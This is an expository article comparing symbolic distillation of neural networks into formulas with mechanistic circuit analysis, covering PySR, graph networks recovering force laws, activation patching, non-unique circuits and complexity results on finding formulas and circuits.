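# Symbolic distillation and circuit analysis as ways to extract what neural networks know

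## Formulas and circuits as two accounts of a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained network is often accurate, but it is almost always unreadable. Someone with a copy can inspect every weight and compute the output for any input, and still not know which regularities the network learned from the data or how it gets from input to output.

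Symbolic distillation and circuit analysis are two ways of extracting what a trained network has learned. Symbolic distillation is a search for a short formula that reproduces the input-output pairs of the network or some part of it. It was developed mainly among physicists, who want equations. Circuit analysis traces which internal parts of the network produce a given behaviour, and how. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks.

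Both accounts refer to the same basic parts of a network. A typical network consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. This function is often relu(x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. One entry in a layer is called a unit or neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. A component is any part of the network that maps some inputs to some outputs, such as a layer or a small sub-network.

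### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression fits the constants in a given formula, such as a and b in y = ax + b. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well. Scientists did this by hand for centuries. Kepler, for example, found in Tycho Brahe's observations that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbital radius. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) gives this example and describes PySR, an open-source library that automates the search.

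The program stores each formula as an expression tree so that it can change formulas mechanically. Operators are at the branching points, and variables and constants are at the tips. The tree for 3.2 + x₁ has three nodes, a plus sign with 3.2 and x₁ below it. A mutation changes one place in a tree, for instance by replacing + with × or by adding or deleting a node. A crossover swaps a branch of one tree with a branch of another.

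PySR begins with several populations of small random formulas and evolves each separately. It draws a few formulas from a population, compares them on accuracy and complexity, and usually picks the best. It then mutates a copy of the winner, or crosses it with another formula, and replaces the oldest member of the population with the result. Removing the oldest instead of the worst keeps the population from settling too early on one kind of formula. After many such rounds, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically, tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimiser, and moves some formulas between populations. It simplifies only occasionally because doing so at every step would remove useful intermediate formulas. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but a single mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y if it hasn't already been simplified.

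By default, complexity is the number of nodes in the expression tree, a crude measure that users can change. Cranmer argues that the simplest expression is the one its user finds easiest to interpret: a dilogarithm seems commonplace to a particle physicist but bizarre to someone who studies fluids. The complexity measure therefore includes an assumption about who will read the formula, made before any fitting starts.

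The search returns a Pareto front, a list of the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, and someone still has to choose one. By default, PySR scores each formula against the next simpler one on the list, dividing the drop in the logarithm of the error by the number of nodes added, and picks the formula with the highest score. Suppose the best five-node formula has an error of 0.1, the best seven-node formula 0.001 and the best nine-node formula 0.0009. The step from five to seven nodes scores ln(100)/2, or about 2.3, and the step from seven to nine scores about 0.05, so PySR picks the seven-node formula. This is a sensible heuristic, but the true formula, if there is one, isn't guaranteed to have the highest score.

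### From a network to a formula

The main weakness of symbolic regression is dimension. The cost of a genetic search grows exponentially with the number of input variables and operators, as Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, point out, which rules out most raw datasets. Their remedy was to train a network first and run the regression on its components. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, turned the idea into a general tool for networks written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. For a single component the procedure has three steps:

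1. Run the trained network on sample data and record the component's inputs and outputs.
2. Run symbolic regression on those pairs, with a separate formula for each output.
3. Choose a formula from the Pareto front and put it in the component's place, so that the rest of the network receives the formula's values.

After replacing parts of a network with formulas, researchers often adjust the resulting model. Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants on the original data because the small errors of several fitted formulas add up. SymTorch also allows the remaining weights to keep training around the formula. If the adjusted model predicts well, the formula can replace the component in a network that has adapted to it. This is weaker evidence that the original component computed the formula than good predictions without any adjustment would be.

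Fitting equations to the components of a trained network can take a much smaller search than fitting them directly to the raw data. Suppose a quantity depends on 100 objects through f(g(x₁) + … + g(x₁₀₀)), with f and g both unknown. If the search has to consider a billion candidates for each function, a direct search has to cover all 10¹⁸ pairs. A network with one component for f and another for g allows two separate searches of a billion candidates each. Networks can also help in choosing an equation's structure. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) treats a network's accuracy as an upper limit for any equation with the same structure, which made it possible to compare structures by training networks before looking for equations.

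All of this assumes that the network divides the computation the way the formula does. Tan and colleagues warn that without a suitable inductive bias (a preference for some solutions, built into the network's structure or training), a network may spread one relationship over several components. Each distilled formula then describes a fragment that means little by itself.

The graph network is the standard example of a helpful inductive bias. It works on a set of objects, such as particles, with connections between pairs of them. A message function takes the properties of two connected objects and returns a vector called a message. The network adds up the messages each object receives, and a node function uses that sum and the object's own properties to compute an updated value, such as the object's acceleration. Some versions add a global function that combines everything into one quantity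 for the whole system, such as its energy. Each function is usually a small ordinary network, and the same message function is applied to every pair, so the order in which the objects are listed makes no difference. The layout resembles Newtonian mechanics in that messages correspond to forces, their sum corresponds to the net force, and the node function could divide by mass. But the messages don't have to equal forces, and a message may have 100 entries where a force has two or three. Cranmer and colleagues did recover several force laws from messages, though this depended a good deal on the conditions.

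### Features and circuits

Circuit analysis has to explain what happens between a network's inputs and outputs, so it must settle what the network's parts are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Even the first step is hard, because many neurons, the obvious choice of parts, respond to several unrelated things.

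Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. A feature is often represented as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A well-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if one direction represented gender.

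A network can represent more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works because a space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Since the directions overlap slightly, active features interfere with one another, but the interference stays low as long as few are active together. Superposition also means that an inventory of individual neurons does not separate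 the network's features. There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and preferred one only tentatively, and Sharkey and colleagues still considered the question open in 2025.

One easy way to look for a known property is to fit a linear model, called a linear probe, to the network's activations and test whether it can predict the property from them. Success shows that the information is present, but experimenters have to interfere with the computation to find out whether the network uses it.

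Ablation, the crudest form of interference, means removing a part of the network, or replacing its activation with a fixed value, to see what the output loses. The choice of value affects the results, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average value of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced activations with their averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, which preserved information about the grammar but removed information about which name occurs twice.

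Wang and colleagues' study also provides the standard example of a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour. This circuit contains 26 attention heads, components that move information between word positions. Together they find the names in the sentence, suppress the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating the attention heads outside it. They checked whether it still did the task as well as the full model, whether it contained every head involved, and whether it contained any that were irrelevant. It did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest tests. The study left the model's non-attention layers intact, so the circuit explains how attention heads route the names but not the rest of the computation.

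Activation patching can isolate a component's role more precisely than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating a component might hurt the answer because the component handles English, landmarks, or places in general. Patching separates these possibilities. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation copied in. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Whatever the prompts share, such as the language, stays constant and doesn't affect the result. A patching result is therefore always relative to a pair of prompts, or a set of pairs.

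The direction in which activations are copied also matters. Copying them from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying them from a corrupted run into a normal one tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a thought experiment that the two tests can disagree. If component C produces the output only when A and B are both working, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still broken, so the sufficiency test misses A. Breaking A alone ruins the output, so the necessity test detects it. If C needs only one of the two, the results are reversed. Real models contain such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that output the name, backup heads partly compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the loss, so an important component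 appeared less than a third as important as it was.

A circuit diagram is a causal claim about what will happen to the output when someone breaks or replaces the parts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a circuit causally necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and causally sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit receives activations from a corrupted run. Neither condition requires the circuit to be the smallest or the only one that meets it.

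### What "what a network knows" can mean

Suppose someone trains a network to predict the accelerations of planets, and it does well. The phrase "what the network knows" could then refer to any of these:

- **A law of the world.** Gravity falls off with the square of the distance. This is a fact about planets, and it would hold if nobody had trained the network.
- **The function a component computes.** This is the full map from the component's inputs to its outputs, including its errors and its behaviour at distances that never occurred in training.
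- **The mechanism that computes the function.** These are the internal steps, and which parts carry them out.

The distinction between function and mechanism resembles one made by the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and from the physical machinery that runs the procedure. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) remark that researchers already know essentially everything about a neural network's machinery, down to each multiplication, and that the difficulty lies in the two levels above it. A law of the world doesn't belong to any of Marr's levels, because it describes the source of the data rather than the network.

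Symbolic distillation looks for a formula for the function a network computes, while circuit analysis looks for the mechanism that computes it. Physicists who use symbolic distillation usually hope to find a physical law, but it takes a further argument to show that the network's function is that law. A network can match a law closely where it had training data and depart from it elsewhere, and an accurate formula for that network would reproduce the departure. A short formula might miss the departure and match the law instead, which would make it better physics but a worse description of the network. The two methods overlap when someone distils the components one by one, because a chain of formulas, each standing for an identified component, describes the mechanism at that level of detail.

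Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, including on new inputs and under intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi split it in two. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's intermediate activations. A formula for a whole network can have the behavioural kind in full and still offer no intermediate steps to compare. (Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the behavioural kind only, so a "faithful circuit" in the literature may have passed just that test.)

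An explanation is usable if a person can do something with it that they couldn't do with the bare weights. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. Physicists more often want to calculate with the result and connect it to existing theory. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI*, Cranmer describes symbolic regression as translating a network's behaviour into a language more familiar to scientists. A distilled equation in terms of mass and distance is usable in that sense. Someone who wants to edit the model can use a list of 26 attention heads, but an astronomer would find it nearly useless.

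The standards of clarity and accuracy conflict. Tan and colleagues point out that F = ma is deliberately inexact, since terms for drag or relativity would reduce its clarity more than they would improve its accuracy. A complete copy of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. The acceptable amount of error depends on the purpose, and someone who needs a safety guarantee will accept less than someone looking for a research idea.

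### One formula, two mechanisms

Two networks can compute the same function, such as the absolute value |x|, with different circuits. One computes it as relu(x) + relu(−x), with one unit for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The other computes it as 2relu(x) − x, with a single relu unit and a direct connection that carries −x to the output. For positive x this gives 2x − x = x, and for negative x it gives 0 − x = −x, so the result is |x| in both cases. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute absolute values and found pairs of units like those in the first circuit.

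Symbolic regression on the inputs and outputs of either network returns |x|, or an equivalent expression, with zero error everywhere. No amount of input-output data could distinguish the two networks, but a single ablation measurement can.

| | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = −3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either network, intact | 3 | 3 |
| relu(x) + relu(−x), without the relu(x) unit | 0 | 3 |
| relu(x) + relu(−x), without the relu(−x) unit | 3 | 0 |
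| 2relu(x) − x, without the relu unit | −3 | 3 |
| 2relu(x) − x, without the direct connection | 6 | 0 |

Removing relu(x) by setting it to zero makes the first network return zero for every positive input and makes the second return a value with the wrong sign. If the experimenter instead substitutes the unit's average, which is 0.25 when inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first network returns 0.25 for every positive input and the second returns 0.5 − x. The numbers change with the method, but the two networks' outputs still differ. They also differ under patching. When the experimenter copies the activation of relu(x) from a run on 3 into a run on −3, the first network outputs 6 and the second outputs 9.

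The first network also shows why a linear probe is weak evidence that a network uses the information the probe recovers. The activation of relu(x) minus that of relu(−x) is exactly x, so a probe can recover the sign of the input perfectly. But the output depends only on the sum of the two activations, which is the same for 3 and −3.

Which account is better depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what either network will return for an input of 7 needs only |x|, and the table of ablations is a less direct way to find out. But |x| doesn't help someone who plans to prune a unit or wants to know what happens when one fails. The formula can even be treated as a very coarse causal model, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any black box has a trivial causal model with one hidden variable, which computes the whole output in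 a single step. Symbolic distillation can tell the two networks apart if it uses finer variables. Distilling the hidden units separately gives relu(x) and relu(−x) for one network and only relu(x) for the other.

Circuit analysis has a similar problem within a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions, listed every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour without error.

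## Mathematical limits on recovering a formula or a mechanism

Some obstacles to recovering a formula or a circuit are mathematical, so better data or more careful experiments would not remove them. Finding the answer may take too long, or several answers may fit all the evidence equally well.

### How much a network shrinks the search

If each half of a nested formula has a billion candidates, distilling the halves separately cuts the search from 10¹⁸ combinations to 2 × 10⁹ candidates. At a million formulas per second, the search then takes about half an hour instead of about 32,000 years. In the example that Cranmer and colleagues use for this count, the true rule is z = y², where y is the sum of exp(x₃) + cos(2x₁) over 100 time steps. A search of the raw data has to find the inner formula and the outer square together, because the right inner formula usually predicts badly when combined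 with the wrong outer one.

The count is an illustration rather than a theorem. A genetic search builds on partly correct formulas instead of trying every combination, and the count leaves out the computation needed to train the network. But searching without a network does fail in practice. When Cranmer and colleagues gave the symbolic regression program Eureqa the properties of every particle in a simulated system, it returned formulas that fitted poorly.

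### Symbolic regression is NP-hard

Even for a single component, no known efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best formula. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that an efficient algorithm that always found the best formula would also give efficient algorithms for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no efficient algorithm can always find the best formula.

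Virgolin and Pissis prove this by rewriting a problem already known to be hard, unbounded subset sum, as a regression problem. The subset sum problem is to decide whether copies of given whole numbers, such as 6, 10 and 15, can add up exactly to a target. A target of 37 is possible, since 6 + 6 + 10 + 15 = 37, but 29 is not. In the regression version, the dataset has a single data point, with inputs x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10 and x₃ = 15 and the target as output. Addition is the only operator allowed, so every formula is a sum of copies of the inputs. For a target of 37, the formula x₁ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has zero error, but for 29 no formula does. A method that always found the best formula would therefore also solve every unbounded subset sum problem.

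Symbolic regression remains NP-hard when formulas can include free constants. Virgolin and Pissis show this by adding a second data point at which all the inputs and the output are zero, which forces any added constant to be zero. In *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also prove NP-hardness, starting instead from a hard problem about connecting points in a graph.

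The theorem concerns the worst case. The case in its proof requires an exact fit to one data point and puts no penalty on long formulas, whereas a physicist wants a short formula that fits many points approximately. Subset sum is also hard only when the numbers are very large, because a table of reachable totals solves it quickly for small ones. Exact algorithms exist for restricted families of formulas, and heuristic searches such as PySR's can succeed often, though without a guarantee.

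Distillation also has the advantage over ordinary regression that the experimenter can choose the inputs. If a network computed 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, feeding it (1, 0, 0) would reveal the coefficient 2, and two more queries would reveal the others. The proof therefore does not carry over directly to distillation. Distillation can still be hard, because a network's function may have no short formula. In practice, the hardness result mostly means that a heuristic search can't guarantee there is no better formula among those it never tried.

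### Why messages must be linear versions of the forces

Even if the search returns an accurate formula for a graph network's messages, the formula may not describe a force. Cranmer and colleagues sketch an argument that partly answers whether it does. Suppose an object with properties v receives messages e₁, e₂ and so on from its neighbours, and the node function φ takes v and the sum of the messages. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the true forces, and ignore mass for now.

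1. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, then φ(v, e₁ + e₂ + …) = f₁ + f₂ + ….
2. It must also be right when there is only one neighbour, so φ(v, e₁) = f₁, φ(v, e₂) = f₂, and so on.
3. Substituting these into the first equation gives φ(v, e₁ + e₂ + …) = φ(v, e₁) + φ(v, e₂) + ….
4. A continuous function that turns sums into sums in this way is linear. So φ(v, e) = Ae, where A is a matrix that may depend on v.
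5. Each force is therefore f = Ae. If messages and forces have the same dimension, A is square. Since forces can point in every direction, A must be able to produce every direction, and a square matrix that can do so has an inverse. Hence e = A⁻¹f.

Each message is then the true force after some combination of rotation, stretching and skewing. One entry of the message may mix the x and y components of the force, but it can't contain the square of either.

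This works because each node sums the messages it receives. In a system of two objects, each object receives only one message, so the network could send the cube of each component of the force and the node function could take the cube root. With three or more objects this fails, because the cube root of a sum of cubes does not generally equal the total force.

The argument depends on each of its assumptions. If every training system contains the same number of objects, n, the network can add a constant b to every message and have the node function subtract (n − 1)b. Cranmer and colleagues trained on systems of four or eight particles, and the formulas they expected to find include such a constant. If messages have 100 entries and forces have three, A has three rows and 100 columns, so at least 97 independent directions in the message have no effect on the prediction, and the message can take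 any value along them. The force is still a linear function of the message, but a single entry of the message need not resemble a force, so Cranmer and colleagues either limited the message to the right dimension or penalised large messages during training. Real networks also predict imperfectly, so the relation is only approximate, and the argument doesn't bound the error.

### Force or acceleration

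Including mass leaves more freedom in what a network's messages can represent. Cranmer and colleagues' networks learned to predict acceleration, which is the force on an object divided by its mass. For gravity, in units where the gravitational constant is 1, object 2 exerts a force of m₁m₂/r² on object 1 and so contributes m₂/r² to its acceleration. A network can send either quantity as the message, as long as its node function divides by m₁ when the message is the force.

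Suppose two objects pull a third object, of mass 2, in the same direction. One has mass 12 and is at distance 2, and the other has mass 9 and is at distance 3.

| Message | From mass 12 | From mass 9 | Sum | Node function | Predicted acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m₁m₂/r² | 6 | 2 | 8 | divide by m₁ | 4 |
| m₂/r² | 3 | 1 | 4 | pass on | 4 |
| m₁²m₂/r² | 12 | 4 | 16 | divide by m₁² | 4 |

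Infinitely many networks predict the same motion, because a network can multiply its messages by any non-zero function of the receiving object's own properties and divide it out again in the node function. This is the dependence of A on v in step 4. Observing how the objects move therefore cannot distinguish these networks.

For example, Cranmer and colleagues extracted the message formula (0.021Δx·m₂ − 0.077Δy·m₂)/r³ for an inverse-square force in three dimensions, where Δx and Δy are the separations along two axes. The power is r³ because Δx/r gives the direction. The mixture of Δx and Δy is the linear transformation that the derivation predicts. The formula includes the mass of the sending particle but not that of the receiving one, so it describes a contribution to the acceleration. Someone who didn't know Newton's law and took the formula for a force would wrongly conclude that the gravitational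 force on an object doesn't depend on the object's mass.

Distilling the node function as well removes the danger of a wrong prediction, since the combined formula gives the same acceleration in every case. Identifying the force requires an extra assumption, such as Newton's third law, which makes the force of object 2 on object 1 equal and opposite to the force of object 1 on object 2. Swapping the objects leaves m₁m₂ unchanged but turns m₂ into m₁, so a rule that messages must come in equal and opposite pairs would exclude m₂/r² and leave only the force, up to a fixed linear transformation. But the researcher would then be supplying some of the physics they hoped to learn from the network.

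Different energy functions can likewise predict the same motion. Cranmer and colleagues also trained a network to output a system's energy, then calculated the motion from the energy's derivatives with respect to position and momentum. Terms that depend only on fixed properties, such as charge, vanish in those derivatives. For charged particles, the fitted pair energy was 0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂, and only the first term affects the motion.

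### Several circuits and several algorithms for one network

A circuit makes a claim about the inside of a network, which interventions can test, but more than one explanation can pass the test. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations of their very small networks in two ways, and neither gave a unique answer. They first searched for circuits and then asked what the parts of each circuit compute. Several circuits fit one network, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also started with an algorithm and searched the activations for places that behave like its variables. Several algorithms matched the same network perfectly under intervention, and a single algorithm could match it in more than one place.

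*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a two-component network. Components A and B each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If B is set to zero, A alone still reproduces the output for every input. So does B alone, and so does the pair. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, even though the network actually uses both components, and gives no reason to choose between A and B.

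Intervening on single components rules out both one-component circuits. If X is 1 and the experimenter sets A to zero, the full network still outputs 1, because B is enough to produce that output, but the circuit consisting of A alone outputs 0. Setting B to zero rules out the circuit consisting of B alone in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that extra interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit, and recommends reporting the whole set when the evidence can't narrow it further.

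"Smallest" is ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network in which six components feed an XOR operation, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component carries x₂, two carry x₁, two carry x₁ XOR x₂, and one is always zero. The network's output is x₂. The x₂ component alone is a sufficient circuit, but so is any pair of one x₁ component and one x₁ XOR x₂ component, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. This gives five sufficient circuits that would each break if any component were removed, and four of them use x₁, which does not affect the network's output.

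The problem also occurs in language models, though toy networks might exaggerate it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier study of Meta's Llama-2 7B in which several circuits produced the answer at the same time.

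One response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or let someone control it, in which case uniqueness doesn't matter. They suggest stricter criteria, or several complementary ones, if people need a single explanation to feel that they understand. Accepting several explanations works well when the rival circuits are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. Either component of the two-component network is enough to predict its normal output, but the choice matters for predicting what happens when A fails, because the two circuits imply different results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers whether different analyses merely pick different members of a set of equivalent circuits, and reports that the circuits it found were not functionally interchangeable.

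### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

Researchers who start from an algorithm usually rely on causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement one. They hypothesize that part of a layer's activation encodes a variable in the algorithm. To test this, they patch that part from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of swaps that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. Because a variable is rarely encoded in a few separate neurons, researchers first apply an invertible function, the alignment map, to rewrite the activation in new coordinates, then make the swap there and convert back.

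The definition of causal abstraction puts no limit on how complicated the alignment map can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, so a match doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. It also assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that in every layer, each possible output can be reached from some activation.

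The idea behind the result is that if each input produces a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can work as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation, assign the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and arrange the coordinates so that each swap produces an activation with the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, regardless of how the network computes its output.

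Sutter and colleagues trained such maps to test whether they can be found in practice, since the proof shows only that they exist. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task like the one with Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second of the two names. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters became able to do the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every step, including the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

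The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly. That assumption can be false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that clearly store sequences non-linearly, though it reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable that way. Linear maps can also mislead by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for, as *Parasite Features* (2026) shows. In one test, a more expressive linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

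Testing the map on new kinds of input is a better safeguard than limiting its form alone. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different sets of names, accuracy fell sharply, as expected if the map had memorised names. But their maps generalised to new examples in their other experiments, so an ordinary held-out test set isn't enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match under intervention doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

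### The cost of finding a circuit

Finding even one of the acceptable circuits can be intractable. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed networks built from ordinary layers, treating each neuron as a separate part. A typical problem is to find a circuit, with no more than a given number of neurons, that reproduces the network's output on its own. For a single input, this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a computer can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it. If the circuit must work for every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, because checking a circuit then involves searching for an input on which it fails.

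These problems remain intractable even for shallow networks. Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help either, since no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum. Adolfi and colleagues think that the gap between one input and all inputs partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset often fail elsewhere.

Some weaker goals are easy. A quasi-minimal circuit is one that works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. The search for one starts with the whole network and considers removing neurons in a fixed order until none are left. The behaviour is intact at the start and gone at the end, so some removal must break it. A binary search, which tests the halfway point and then keeps halving the remaining stretch, finds such a removal in about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. However, every other neuron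 in the circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which delete one component at a time if the output barely changes, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

Hadad and colleagues show that repeated passes can produce a circuit in which removing any single component breaks the behaviour, but the number of tests grows with the square of the network's size. Removing two components together may still leave the behaviour intact. In their XOR example, a circuit made of the x₂ component and both x₁ components fails if any one of the three is removed, but works if both x₁ components are removed together.

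As with formulas, methods for finding circuits may still work on particular networks even if the problem is hard in the worst case. Researchers can translate some circuit problems into the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. This is the best-known NP-complete problem, but existing programs can solve many large cases of it. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't.

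Formal guarantees are possible on a small scale. Hadad and colleagues join a network to a copy of its circuit, give both the same input, and use verification software to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance throughout a region of inputs. They did this for standard vision networks and found that tiny changes to the input broke circuits discovered by ordinary sampling. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees about a different weakness, which is that the discovered circuit can change when the dataset that defines the behaviour changes.

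### What each method leaves undetermined

Complexity theory gives little reason to prefer formulas to circuits. Fitting a formula to a fixed dataset and finding a small circuit for one input are both NP-complete when posed as yes-or-no questions. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder. Proving that a formula agrees with a network everywhere is a similar problem, because both require ruling out every possible counterexample.

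Symbolic distillation and circuit analysis differ more in what the evidence determines. In a graph network with small enough messages, the messages must be linear in the forces because the network sums them. A circuit analyst who uses a linear alignment map has to assume linearity, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows how much depends on that assumption. The graph network's messages are also determined up to a linear transformation, which may depend on the receiving object, plus a constant if the number of objects is fixed. No result on circuits gives such a compact description of all the explanations that fit a network. Which ones fit depends on the interventions, inputs and maps that the researcher allows.

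However, this advantage comes from the graph network's design, and symbolic distillation doesn't generally have it. A component of an ordinary network can pass on a quantity in any coordinates that the next component can convert back, and a formula fitted to the first component will describe the quantity in those coordinates.

Interventions can reduce uncertainty about circuits, as they do for the two components that copy X. They can also establish whether a particular graph network's messages depend on m₁. But they can't show that m₁m₂/r² should be called a "force" and m₂/r² should not. That distinction depends on physical principles such as Newton's third law, and a network can predict accelerations perfectly without representing those principles.

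## Experiments that recover known physical laws from graph networks

Symbolic distillation is easiest to check when the experimenter already knows the correct formula. In the usual test, a simulator moves particles according to a chosen force law, a graph network learns to predict their motion, and symbolic regression fits a formula to the network's messages. The experimenter then compares this formula with the simulator's force law.

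### The 2019 experiments

In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) simulated groups of six bodies that attract one another with a force proportional to 1/r or 1/r², and a hanging string of ten linked nodes. They trained a graph network to predict how each body's velocity would change over the next time step. Each message in the network had as many entries as the force has components, two for motion in a plane and three for motion in space. After training, each entry was close to a linear combination of the components of the true force.

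The team then used Eureqa to fit a formula to one message entry from the 1/r system. It returned (0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r², where m₂ is the mass of the sending body. This has the right form because it is a linear combination of m₂Δx/r² and m₂Δy/r², the components of an attraction of strength m₂/r. The receiving body's mass could not have appeared because the search used only Δx, Δy, r and m₂.

Keeping messages narrow also helped the networks generalize, a benefit that doesn't depend on extracting formulas. The team trained networks on systems of four or six bodies and tested them on systems of other sizes. When messages had more entries than the force has components, the error grew steeply as bodies were added. Networks with two or three entries did better. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that wide messages let a network "cheat" by copying the sender's properties into the message and leaving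 the node function to work out the forces. A method like that, learned on six bodies, may fail with a seventh. They did not inspect the wide messages to confirm this.

### Six forces and four ways of training

The 2020 study by Cranmer and colleagues covered more forces and varied the training. The particles, four or eight at a time, interacted through a 1/r attraction, a 1/r² attraction, electric charge, springs, damped springs, or a force that switches off when two particles are closer than 2 units. For each system the team ran 10,000 simulations and trained networks to predict every particle's acceleration. They compared four kinds of network:

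- **Standard.** Messages have 100 entries, with no restriction.
- **Bottleneck.** Messages have two or three entries, to match the force.
- **L1.** Messages have 100 entries, but training adds a penalty proportional to their absolute values, which pushes unneeded entries towards zero.
- **KL.** Each of the 100 entries is a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the network computes. Training penalises departures from mean 0 and variance 1 (by a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so an entry that carries no information costs nothing.

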